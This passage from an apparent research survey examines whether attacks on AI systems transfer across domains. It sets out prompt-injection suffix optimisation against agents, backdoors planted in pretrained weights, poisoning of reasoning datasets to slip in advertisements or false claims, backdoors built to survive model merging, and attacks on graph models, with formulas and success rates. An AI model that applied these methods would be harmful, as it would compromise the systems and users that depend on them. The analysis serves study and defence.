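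GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better. The original email attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks, based on the techniques in the successful ones. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The researchers did not repeat the transfer tests on any of the newer models, so it is unknown whether a change of setting would reduce the attacks' success as much on those models.

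### A fixed goal or a new suite of tasks

An attacker may pursue one goal against many users, or may reuse a text for new goals in new applications. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested these cases separately in *Learning to Inject*, using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four suites: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.

Their attack, AutoInject, starts from a fixed template that states the attacker's goal. A small language model learns to write a suffix of up to 30 tokens to follow it. Nearly all early attempts fail, so success alone gives the model little to learn from. A second model therefore estimates the probability r_pref that a new suffix is better than the best one so far. The reward is

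R = 0.7 · r_sec + 0.3 · r_util + γ · r_pref,

where r_sec is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal and r_util is 1 if it also completed the user's task. The weight γ falls from 0.8 to 0.1 during training, as real successes become more common.

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the user's exact task and can test up to 260 suffixes on it. For the transfer tests, Chen and colleagues trained suffixes on five banking examples with GPT-5-nano as the victim, then reused them unchanged in two tests. One paired a single goal with all 16 banking tasks, and the other used eight pairs of task and goal, two from each suite. The next table compares the results with those for a ready-made template without a trained suffix.

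| Victim model | Template only, whole benchmark | Suffix trained on each pair, whole benchmark | Transfer: one goal, 16 banking tasks | Transfer: 8 pairs from four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 50.4% | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.2% | 48.0% | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 8.0% | 39.6% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 23.6% | 58.0% | 1.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.2% | 11.5% | Not reported | 10.0% |

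Transfer across four suites seems to work better than transfer within banking, probably because the two tests use different attacker goals and some goals are easier to achieve than others. If only the domain mattered, transfer within banking should work at least as well. The "one goal" test also includes suffixes made for other goals, since only two of the five came from examples with that goal.

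The last column covers only eight of the benchmark's 949 pairs, so it also does not show that a suffix from banking is almost as good as one trained on the target. Chen and colleagues give no result for the template alone on those eight, so some of the success may not be due to the suffix. They also report that their most widely successful suffix worked on 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini-2.5-flash, or 7%. If they tried it on every pair, the eight pairs are far from typical.

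RL-Hammer, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, provides clearer evidence that the domain can matter. It learned from 114 banking examples on GPT-5-nano and wrote a new text for each target. On the same model, it succeeded on both banking pairs and on none of the six from other suites. However, the two banking pairs shared one goal and the other six had different goals, so the failures could come from the new domain, the new goals or both.

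Transfer across suites also made the attack easier to notice. On the eight pairs, GPT-4o-mini completed 75% of the users' tasks without an attack and 37.5% with a transferred suffix. For Gemini-2.5-flash, the figure fell from 50% to 6.7%. In the test with one goal and 16 banking tasks, the suffixes usually disrupted the user's task less. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore need to know more about the task than one who only wants the agent to carry out an instruction.

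### Following instructions and matching topics

Attacks that rely on a model's general tendency to follow instructions seem to require less knowledge of the domain than attacks that rely on topical similarity. On the retriever ANCE, for example, a passage optimised for general questions lost nearly all of its success on financial ones. Attacks on agents lost less success when their text was already in the context, with drops of about 10 points for tools that steal prompts and 21 points for emails given to a coding agent.

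One reason may be that an injected text can appeal to something nearly all tasks have in common. ContextLeak's attacker tries to present the tool as a necessary first step or a shared interface for every request in a category. Such a claim can be equally persuasive for a recipe search and a hotel booking, whereas no single passage can be equally close to both queries in a retriever's vector space unless the retriever has a weakness such as Contriever's long vectors.

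The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in their models, baselines and degree of domain change. Injected instructions can also work better when they fit the task. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, successful emails against GPT-4o-mini had to appear consistent with the user's request, whereas the weaker model Phi-3 followed direct commands. If newer models reject instructions unrelated to the task, attackers will need to know more about the task.

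Attackers may again need topical knowledge if the agent searches for tools before choosing one. ContextLeak assumes that the agent sees all of its tools at once. An agent with hundreds of tools may first search their descriptions for the ones that fit the task, and a description written for every task could then rank below tools that match the query. ToolHijacker, an earlier attack, originally optimised for both this search and the final choice of tool. Jia and colleagues removed the search stage when they adapted it for comparison in their experiment, so their results apply only to tools that the agent has already loaded.

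## Poisoned models and training data when the victim's domain is unknown

Corpus poisoning leaves the victim's model unchanged, but an attacker can also change the model by publishing altered weights or adding altered examples to a public training set. The victim then often fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data) or combines it with other models. The attack has to survive these changes and still work on the victim's queries, but an attacker who doesn't know the victim's domain has neither those queries nor the fine-tuning data that may erase the attack.

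Most of these attacks plant a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and then gives the output the attacker chose.

### Anticipating the victim's fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes an altered copy of BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune to classify text. If a victim turns it into a spam filter, a spammer can get an email through by including a trigger word such as "cf". The attacker looks for weights θ that

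minimise L_P( FT(θ) ),

where FT(θ) stands for the weights after the victim's fine-tuning, and L_P is the model's error in giving the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger.

The attacker has no control over FT, but can estimate what one small step of it would do. With learning rate η, the step changes L_P by about

−η · ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ),

where L_FT is the victim's training loss. In an invented example with two weights, suppose the gradients are (1, 2) for the backdoor and (2, −3) for the victim's task. Their dot product is −4, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the backdoor's error by about 0.04. If the victim's gradient were (2, 1) instead, the dot product would be 4, and the victim's own training would strengthen the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore

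minimise L_P(θ) + λ · max( 0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ) ).

The second term penalises weights at which the two gradients conflict, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The attacker needs data to compute L_FT, and the choice of data depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. With "full data knowledge", the attacker has the victim's fine-tuning dataset, for example because it is public. Under "domain shift", the attacker uses a proxy dataset for a similar task in another domain. In both settings the attacker knows what kind of task the victim will train the model for.

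A further addition, "embedding surgery", depends less on the victim's data. Before the optimisation, the attacker replaces the trigger's word vector with the average vector of ten words that suggest the desired label, such as "great" for positive reviews. The trigger is rare, so it hardly ever occurs in the victim's data, and fine-tuning barely changes its vector. Under domain shift, the attacker favours frequent words when choosing the ten, because these are more likely to suggest the same label in other domains.

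### Success with the victim's data and with a proxy

The table shows how often the trigger made the fine-tuned model give the attacker's label to a text from another class. Simple poisoning trains the model on examples with the trigger, without accounting for fine-tuning.

| Victim's task | Attacker's data | Simple poisoning | Gradient penalty | Penalty and surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | Victim's own | 100% | 100% | 100% |
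| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic language | Victim's own | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic language | Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Toxic language | Twitter posts | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Spam | Victim's own | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam | Lingspam emails | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

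For sentiment and toxic language, the full method worked almost as well with a proxy dataset as with the victim's data. A proxy on the same subject as the victim's data was not always better. Among the sentiment proxies, simple poisoning failed only with IMDb, even though IMDb consists of film reviews, like the victim's data.

For spam, the attack seems to work slightly better with the proxy than with the real data, but it leaves the filter hardly usable. The victim's filter scored 68.8 on clean emails (macro F1, an average over the two classes that reaches 100 for a perfect filter), compared with 98.8 when the attacker had the victim's data, and a victim who tested it would notice. Some of the 60.5% may not be due to the trigger, since a filter this poor also misses ordinary spam. Simple poisoning damages the filter even more, with a score of 41.0 in both settings. Kurita and colleagues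 suggest that spam is hard to attack because the emails contain such strong signs of being spam, including repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

Many of the other results are at or near 100%, which could hide how much knowing the data helps. Kurita and colleagues also had the victim fine-tune with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. They left out spam, where training became unstable.

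| Victim's task | Attacker's data | Simple poisoning | Gradient penalty | Penalty and surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Victim's own | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |
| Toxic language | Victim's own | 56.7% | 64.2% | 100% |
| Toxic language | Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
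| Toxic language | Twitter posts | 49.6% | 66.7% | 91.3% |

With the full method, having the victim's data raises the attack's success rate by 7 to 13 points for sentiment and 9 to 18 points for toxic language. For sentiment, the victim's training settings have a larger effect, lowering success from 100% to 63.1% even when the attacker has all the data.

For sentiment, the success rate of the gradient penalty alone falls from 50.5% with the victim's data to between 10% and 30% with a proxy, and with Yelp or Amazon reviews it does worse than simple poisoning. The success rate of embedding surgery alone falls from 38.6% to between 30% and 33%. A wrong domain therefore weakens the part of the attack that predicts the victim's training much more than the part that puts the backdoor where training has little effect.

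A backdoor also works only if the trigger appears in the query. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, so that the model would classify any review mentioning one of them as positive. The attack succeeded every time, but they tested it only with full data knowledge.

### Backdoors for unknown later training

Kurita and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's task. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) assume a victim who fine-tunes several times, first on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targets and then on tasks from entirely different domains. The attacker chooses the target task but cannot foresee the later ones.

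Their method also compares gradients, but uses them to choose the trigger. It searches for trigger words τ that

maximise cos( G_b(τ), G_c ),

where G_b is the gradient for the backdoor and G_c the gradient for the clean target task. If the two point in similar directions, training that keeps the model good at the task also maintains the backdoor. With an ordinary trigger, the cosine was 0.20, and success fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. With the optimised trigger, the cosine was 0.60 and success stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues report that over 99% of the backdoor's effect survived across their task sequences, while representative earlier methods lost 50% to 70%.

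Their theoretical argument assumes that the model stays at least as good at the target task throughout. The attacker therefore has to pick an ability that the victim will want to keep, but doesn't need to know the victim's other domains.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) uses an approach that resembles embedding surgery on a larger scale. It attacks models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. Without access to the user's data, the attacker finds the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least and plants the backdoor only there. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor worked 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two simulated environments and 79.8% of the time on real robots. An earlier attack, BadVLA, worked 31.7%, 39.4% and 36.6% of the time in the same three settings.

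Backdoors without such protection vary in how well they survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used programming data to plant a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes the model reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). After the model was fine-tuned to classify news, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, although the model classified news as accurately as one without a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in AI agents still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning on the same or closely related data. The two experiments used different backdoors and amounts of poisoned data, so they don't show that fine-tuning in a new domain erases a backdoor faster than fine-tuning in the original one.

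Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that misbehave only after the victim fine-tunes them. During the attack they simulated the victim's fine-tuning with a general instruction dataset, and found that a dataset similar to the victim's worked no better. The outcome still depended on the victim's data. Attacks meant to insert advertisements succeeded in anywhere from almost none to about two thirds of responses. Success was lowest when the victim used general instructions much like the attacker's own, possibly because such data teaches the model to answer ordinary requests without advertising.

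### Chemistry examples that change answers about privacy

An attacker who poisons training examples rather than editing the weights has even less control. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) consider public datasets of worked reasoning, which developers use to train language models to reason before answering. Each example has a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The attacker changes only the reasoning, leaving the questions unchanged and the answers correct.

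To build the poisoned examples, the attacker

1. picks some examples as carriers, here questions on organic chemistry;
2. writes questions on the subject to be manipulated, such as online privacy, and has a reasoning model answer them with the desired bias;
3. has a language model blend each piece of biased reasoning into the reasoning of a carrier.

For example, a solution to a chemistry problem might compare choosing reagents carefully with protecting research data, and then recommend NordVPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic.

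Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned 10 of the 1,000 examples in a dataset, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on it, and asked 100 new questions on the target subject. The unpoisoned base model never showed the behaviour they wanted.

| Attacker's aim | Questions on chemistry (related) | Questions on online privacy (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an advertisement | 79% (for an invented textbook) | 69% (for NordVPN) |
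| Teach a false concept | 43% (only benzene-like structures are aromatic) | 22% (VPNs make users completely anonymous) |

When the subject is unrelated, the advertisement's success falls by 10 points, or about an eighth, while the false concept's falls by half. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a false concept has to compete with correct information from the model's original training. An advertisement can go into an otherwise correct answer without contradicting anything the model has learned. A related carrier probably helps the false concept compete, because the model can apply the false idea to an actual problem in its chemistry reasoning. In the unrelated case, the claim about VPNs is only an aside.

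A test that varied the model's reasoning limit supports this explanation. Advertisements appeared about 80% of the time at every limit. The false concept became 12% less frequent as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which suggests that the model was correcting itself, but the error returned beyond 4,096 tokens.

One weakness of the comparison between related and unrelated subjects is that the product and the false claim changed along with the subject. It may be easier to make the model recommend a textbook than a VPN, or accept one false claim than another. Planting the NordVPN advertisement in examples about privacy would give a matched comparison. With only 100 questions, chance could also account for part of the 10-point gap.

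Chaudhari and colleagues write that the attacker doesn't need to know "which specific tasks users will query". But the attacker does know that the subject is privacy, and the poisoned reasoning discusses it at length. Only the carrier questions come from another domain. The experiment shows that an attacker can hide material about one subject in examples about another, so filtering a dataset by the subject of its questions is a poor defence. The experiment does not test an attacker who has to guess what users will ask about.

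The effect also persisted after later training in other domains. Three more rounds of training on clean reasoning data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. On a smaller model, training on pairs of better and worse mathematical solutions lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's mathematics score from 63.8% to 51.2%.

### Attacks that have to survive merging

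Developers can also combine several fine-tuned models without any further training. In the basic form of model merging, they compute

M = M_base + Σᵢ cᵢ · Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the difference between the i-th fine-tuned model's weights and those of the shared base model, and cᵢ, often around 0.3, sets how much of it to add. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, study an attacker who supplies one of these models and doesn't know the others, the coefficients or the merging method. An attack that ignores merging can disappear completely. A backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning worked every time before the merge and never afterwards.

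RogueMerge therefore simulates the merge during training. It draws a coefficient c at random, finds the small change ε to the weights that would harm the attack most, and trains the attacker's contribution Δ to

minimise E_c [ max₍‖ε‖≤δ₎ L( M_base + c · Δ + ε ) ],

where L is the attack's loss and δ limits the size of ε. The change ε stands in for the other models, much as a proxy dataset stands in for the victim's data.

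Zhang and colleagues tested four attack aims, each on an in-domain and an out-of-domain set of unseen queries. For the backdoor and for prompt injection, in-domain queries came from the attacker's own task, instruction following, and out-of-domain queries came from other tasks, such as mathematics. For jailbreaking (getting a model to produce harmful content it should refuse), the in-domain queries were simple harmful requests like the attacker's examples, and the out-of-domain queries came from different collections, some with strategies devised by real users. For system prompt extraction, the in-domain hidden prompts came from the attacker's source and the out-of-domain ones from other sources. The table gives averages over four merging methods.

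| Aim | In-domain, clean merge | In-domain, attacked | Out-of-domain, clean merge | Out-of-domain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection | 29.5% | 48.3% | 34.6% | 47.3% |
| Jailbreaking | 2.0% | 77.3% | 27.0% | 68.3% |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 78.9% |

Success out of domain is at most nine points lower, and for system prompt extraction it is slightly higher. But Zhang and colleagues warn that out-of-domain success is "not strictly lower", because the two sets are different kinds of query and don't form a scale of difficulty. In the clean merges, with no attack on the weights, the out-of-domain jailbreaks already worked 27% of the time, compared with 2% for the simple in-domain requests. The attack therefore added about 75 points in its own domain and 41 in the others, a much larger drop than the one in the raw rates.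 The backdoor's rates don't need this adjustment, because its trigger did nothing in the clean merges, and they barely fell when the task changed.

Weaker attacks can even do better out of domain. LoBAM, an older backdoor method, succeeded on 22.5% of in-domain queries and 51.9% of out-of-domain queries. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result.

The attack also succeeded about as often when the attacker's model specialised in medicine or in several languages instead of following instructions. But merging more models weakened the attack, and jailbreaking success fell from 88% to 63.8% as the number of merged tasks rose to five.

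RogueMerge also tries to prepare for unfamiliar queries. If P is the distribution of the attacker's own examples, the method trains against the worst distribution Q within a short distance of it:

max₍W(Q, P) ≤ ρ₎ E₍z∼Q₎[ loss(z) ].

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples' vectors must move to turn P into Q. Unlike total variation, it treats two rewordings of a question as close. In one merging method, this step raised jailbreaking success from 42% to 76% in domain, but only from 61% to 67.7% out of domain. Zhang and colleagues keep ρ small because a larger value makes the model less useful and allows vectors that no real text would produce. The training therefore mainly covers variations on the attacker's own examples, and few out-of-domain queries are that close to those examples.

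## Why mismatched training fails or makes an attack worse

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of queries in its source domain and 20% in another domain. These two figures don't show whether the optimisation helped in the second domain. That depends on the baseline, the success rate of random noise or an unoptimised message. There are three possible outcomes:

- partial transfer, if the baseline is lower, say 5%, so that optimising still paid off;
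- no transfer, if the baseline is also about 20%, so that the attacker gained nothing;
- harm, if the baseline is higher, say 40%, so that the attacker would have done better without optimising.

Papers often describe all three as poor transfer.

### Attacks on graph foundation models

Recent experiments on graphs show both partial transfer and no transfer. A graph is a set of items joined by links. In the citation network Cora, the items are research papers, the links are citations, and the task is to assign each paper to a subject. An ordinary graph neural network learns from one graph and works on that graph. A graph foundation model is pretrained to work on many graphs, including graphs with no items or features in common. It first converts every graph's data into one shared representation. Kumar and Mishra (2026) attacked six of these models in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through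 Their Shared Representation*.

Two of the six, ZeroG and OFA, turn each item's text and each class description into vectors in the same space, then give the item the class with the most similar vector. In the cross-domain tests, the attacker computes one vector on Cora and adds it unchanged to the item vectors of another graph. A real attacker could edit the text but not the vectors, so the results are upper limits on what a real attack could achieve. Kumar and Mishra define success as the share of the model's accuracy that the attack removes, so success is negative when an attack improves accuracy.

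Kumar and Mishra first moved attacks from Cora to Citeseer, another citation network. A task-loss attack picks the vector that most increases the model's error on Cora. A prototype attack moves items towards a class prototype, a vector that represents a whole class, much like a centroid (*Graph Foundation Models*, 2025). The prototype attack reached 0.65 on Citeseer and the task-loss attack 0.11. They explain that citation networks share the prototype's direction, while the task-loss attack fits the particular arrangement of Cora's classes.

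The comparison has two weaknesses. The paper says the prototype attack needed "a quarter of the budget", but it is unclear whether the task-loss attack had the same budget or four times as much. In a related test, the model labelled only 27% of Citeseer's papers correctly before any attack, which Kumar and Mishra call chance level. If accuracy started at the same level here, a success of 0.65 means it fell from 27% to about 9%.

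An attack built on Cora reached 0.05 against ZeroG on a graph from the social network Reddit. A random vector of the same size reached 0.055, so the attack did not transfer. An attack on Instagram data reached 0.20, but the paper gives no random figure for it. The paper also gives no matched result for a single vector built on Reddit's own data. Attacks that perturbed each Reddit item separately reached 1.00, but that is much easier than finding one vector for all items.

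The most careful test kept the optimiser, the objective and the budget the same and changed only whether the vector could point in any direction or only along the 16 directions in which the shared representation varies most. Kumar and Mishra treat PubMed, a citation network, as a distant domain.

| Budget (vector length) | Allowed directions | Success on Cora | Success on PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
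| 1.34 | Any | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 1.34 | 16 shared | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 2.68 | Any | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 2.68 | 16 shared | 0.51 | 0.22 |

At the larger budget, the unrestricted attack and a random vector both reached about 0.06 on PubMed, so the attack did not transfer. About half of its budget went into directions outside the 16 shared ones. The restricted attack was a third less successful than the unrestricted attack on Cora, but it transferred partially to PubMed.

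### Fitting the source sample

An attack optimised on only a few queries can exploit features that those queries share by accident. The experimenter can test for this by running the attack on new queries from the source domain. If the success rate falls there too, the attack has overfitted to the sample, and more source queries should help. If it falls only in the target domain, the attack relies on something that is true of the source domain but not of the target, and more source queries will not help.

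In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), the attacker optimised one piece of text on 10 examples from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. The text worked less well on 500 examples from another collection, SEP, than on unseen AlpacaFarm examples. The attacker had seen neither test set, so fitting the 10 examples too closely cannot by itself explain the gap. SEP may differ from AlpacaFarm in subject and form, or it may be harder to attack.

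Earlier work on images did not separate these explanations. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) found that universal perturbations changed more ImageNet labels when the attacker had more ImageNet photographs, and presented this as a sign that the perturbations depend on the target's data. But a larger sample also reduces sampling error, which would produce the same improvement even if the domain stayed the same.

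*FACL-Attack* (2024) tried to remove features specific to the source domain. An image's frequencies range from broad shapes to fine detail, and some vary more between domains than others. A plain generator attack lowered the average accuracy of classifiers in other domains from 90.9% to 51.1%. Randomising all frequencies during training lowered it to 47.2%. The full method, which randomises mainly the frequencies that vary between domains and also trains the generator to rely on the stable ones, lowered it to 44.1%. Source-specific features therefore explain some of the success that attacks lose in other domains.

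### Averaging over varied queries

An attack can also fail because no single text or pattern works for all the queries. In that case, it will fail even if the attacker optimises it on the exact test queries. Splitting the queries into narrower groups and optimising a separate attack for each should work.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) effectively ran this test in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*. They altered documents to rank higher for groups of about 20 similar queries from MSMARCO, and used the same queries for training and testing. Their best attack raised every document for at least half of the queries in its group, 93.4% of documents for at least three quarters of the queries, and only 48.6% for every query. In a second collection, with about six queries per group, it raised 70% of documents for every query.

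Part of this drop comes from requiring success on all 20 queries in a group. If an attack had an independent 96.5% chance of success on each query, it would succeed on all 20 only 49% of the time. But it would almost never miss more than five, and the real attack missed more than five for 6.6% of the documents. Some groups are probably too varied for one altered document to succeed on every query.

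Optimisation could also do worse here than a simple method. HotFlip raised 9.6% of the documents for every query, while adding five random words from the group's queries raised 33.9%. This is not harm in the sense above, because the simple method also relies on knowledge of the queries.

### Moving in the wrong direction

Let g_S be the direction in which a small change most increases the attack's average score on the source, and g_T the same for the target. An attacker who takes a step of length ε along g_S changes the target's score by about

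ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g_S and g_T. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the step helps in the target domain. If it is more, the step hurts. A random step in d dimensions changes the target's score by zero on average, with a typical cosine of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for vectors of 1,024 numbers.

Two unrelated directions in such a space are nearly at right angles, so a complete mismatch should usually produce no transfer. A small step makes the attack worse only if the two domains lie in opposite directions from the unoptimised text, as they did in the worked example with queries on a plane. That example exaggerates the risk because a plane has only two dimensions.

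If the retriever uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors, larger steps can weaken the attack even when they are at right angles to the target's queries. Suppose the plain message has a cosine of 0.6 with those queries, and the optimiser turns its vector by 45 degrees towards a direction unrelated to them. The cosine falls to 0.6 · cos 45°, or about 0.42, and the passage may drop out of the results. With the dot product, adding an unrelated component leaves the score unchanged. The attacker therefore risks most when the plain message already ranks well and the retriever uses cosine similarity.

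An experimenter with data from both domains can identify this cause by measuring θ, or by recording success in both domains during the optimisation. If success rises on new source queries but falls below its starting value on the target, the attack is moving in the wrong direction.

In such tests, changing the surrogate can look like changing the domain. *EMPRA* (2024) reports that attacks on search rankings weaken significantly when crafted on models trained on out-of-domain data. Guzmán and Yaacoub also varied the surrogate's training domain in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Examples in NLP*, an undated student poster. They altered sentences from the victim's domain to mislead the surrogate, then gave them to the victim. When both models judged sentiment, the victim lost 24% to 31% of its accuracy with a surrogate from a similar domain and 10% to 17% with one from a different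 domain. When the surrogate had learned another task, the loss was below 9% in either case. The poster has no random control, so these figures cannot distinguish partial transfer from no transfer.

### Processing that removes the shared direction

The source and target may share a useful direction that the victim's own processing removes. One such step is standardisation,

z = (x − m) / s,

where m and s are the average and spread of the vectors in the victim's data. If the attacker adds the same vector δ to every item, the average becomes m + δ, and

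(x + δ − (m + δ)) / s = (x − m) / s.

The attack cancels out, whatever direction δ has, but this protection depends on the share of items the attacker changes. Adding δ to a share p of the items moves the average m by only p · δ, so each altered item keeps a shift of (1 − p) · δ. One crafted passage among a million would keep nearly all of its shift. The full shift also remains if the victim computed m in advance from clean data.

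Kumar and Mishra say that ZeroG resists an attack that works on OFA because of standardisation. A vector built on Cora reached 0.43 on PubMed with OFA, which does not standardise, but only 0.01 with ZeroG, which does. However, the same kind of attack reached 0.72 on Citeseer with ZeroG, so standardisation does not always cancel it. The two models also differ in other ways. Repeating the attack on ZeroG with standardisation turned off would show how much standardisation contributes to its resistance.

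Kumar and Mishra did run such a comparison on a third model, GraphAny, though with an attack built on the target's own data. Standardisation lowered the attack's success from 0.38 to 0.11. When the attacker accounted for standardisation while optimising the attack, success rose to 0.39.

### How much direct evidence there is for harm

Harm from mismatched training is difficult to measure. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's search tests, the plain message never reached the top 10, so no optimised passage could do worse. When the baseline is higher, detecting a small drop takes many queries. Distinguishing 15% from a baseline of 20% at the usual level of confidence takes about 460 queries in each condition, if the two sets of queries are independent.

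The clearest matched control comes from a test of product recommendations. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave the language model Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines. They added text to one machine's description and optimised it for one order of the list. They then shuffled the list 200 times and compared the machine's rank with and without the text.

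The mismatch here was in the order of the products, while the user's question stayed the same. For an expensive machine that the model hardly ever recommended, the text improved the rank in about 40% of the trials and lowered it in very few. For a cheaper machine that usually ranked second, it lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The cheaper machine had more room to drop, so any harm could be easier to detect. But gains and losses would also be about equally common if the text had no effect and the model's answers varied by chance. On average, therefore, the attack did not transfer for the cheaper machine, though it may have done harm in some orders. Shuffling the list during the optimisation made the losses negligible.

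The evidence from prompt injection is weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, tested attacks on two tasks not used in the optimisation. On GPT-4o-mini, an older optimised attack succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a set of unoptimised prompts. But across five models, both averaged about 21%. The older attack did not start from those unoptimised prompts, so they are not a matched control. Li and colleagues' own method did start from them, and it raised the average on the new tasks to 36.6%.

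Chen and colleagues' agent attacks show a similar pattern. On three of four models, suffixes transferred within banking did worse than the template alone did on the whole benchmark, but the two tests used different goals and tasks.

The closest evidence that a domain mismatch can make an attack worse comes from Kurita and colleagues' gradient penalty. With Yelp or Amazon reviews as the proxy data, the penalty did worse than simple poisoning under the harsher fine-tuning settings. It still helped with the three other proxy datasets. On spam, it failed badly even with the victim's own data, so the penalty can do harm without any mismatch.

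Kumar and Mishra's attack did worse than random changes on OpenGraph, another of their six models, but they had not changed the domain in that test. The attack changed links in the graph by following a gradient that left out most of the links' effect on the model. With 5% of PubMed's links changed, it scored −0.059, meaning the model became slightly more accurate, while random changes scored 0.029. In a separate test, a version that included the missing part of the gradient did better than random changes.

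| Experiment | Mismatch | Optimised attack | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju, cheaper machine | Order of products | Rank fell about as often as it rose | Same list without the text |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Task and model | 2% | 20% (other unoptimised prompts) |
| Kurita and colleagues, Yelp reviews | Domain | 14.3% | 25.5% (simple poisoning) |
| Kurita and colleagues, Amazon reviews | Domain | 10.3% | 14.7% (simple poisoning) |
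| Kumar and Mishra, OpenGraph on PubMed | None (incomplete gradient) | −0.059 | 0.029 (random changes) |

Only two of these five results, both from Kurita and colleagues, change the domain and nothing else, and their control is a simpler attack, not an unoptimised one. The closest image result is from Naseer and colleagues, whose generator trained on X-rays barely outperformed noise on one classifier. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that text triggers built on one set of film reviews still lowered accuracy by 18% to 34% on a classifier trained on another set. The geometry is stronger evidence than the experiments that these attacks can do harm in the wrong domain.

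Optimisation can backfire even in ordinary prompt tuning, without an attacker. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 12 tuning runs improved a model's accuracy on the questions used for tuning, but three of them lowered it on new questions. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse at chess puzzles, while another model's prompt improved all seven. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026), prompts tuned on one game task often failed to help on another. The first result involves only new questions and the chess result involves a change of model, so neither shows the effect of changing domain.

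### Consequences for defence and testing

Keeping query logs private hides the exact wording of queries and how often people ask them. This stops an attacker from copying a query into a passage. It may also help an organisation whose users ask unusual questions full of internal names and abbreviations, because public data may be as different from its queries as Cora is from Reddit.

Keeping query logs private doesn't hide their subject, which an attacker can often guess. A small sample of queries may also be enough. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), an image optimised for 100 random queries ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, while the ordinary image that ranked first most often did so for only 102. Methods that reduce this kind of dominance in ordinary data did not stop attacks aimed at a single concept. Hiding the logs also gives little protection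 when a retriever favours long vectors, or when an agent always loads the attacker's tool description.

Changing the victim's processing can stop an unprepared attacker, but the GraphAny results show that a prepared one can adapt. Such changes can also make an attack more successful. The model GFT replaces each vector with the nearest entry from a fixed list. Kumar and Mishra found that adding random noise as a defence raised the attack's success on GFT from 0.49 to 0.68, because the noise changed which entry was nearest.

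Detection worked better. The detector measured how far an input's representation lay from those of clean inputs, which requires no knowledge of the attacker's source domain. On GraphAny, it separated attacked inputs from clean ones perfectly. When the attacker also optimised to avoid detection, the detector's performance fell nearly to chance, but the attack's success fell from 0.37 to 0.12. Detection was much weaker on ZeroG, whose text vectors vary in many more directions. A dense retriever's vectors may also vary in many directions.

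Testing only on matched domains can make a system look less safe than it is. The unrestricted vector removed 76% of the model's accuracy on Cora but did no better than chance on PubMed, so the Cora result is weak evidence of what an attacker could do if they cannot obtain data like the victim's.

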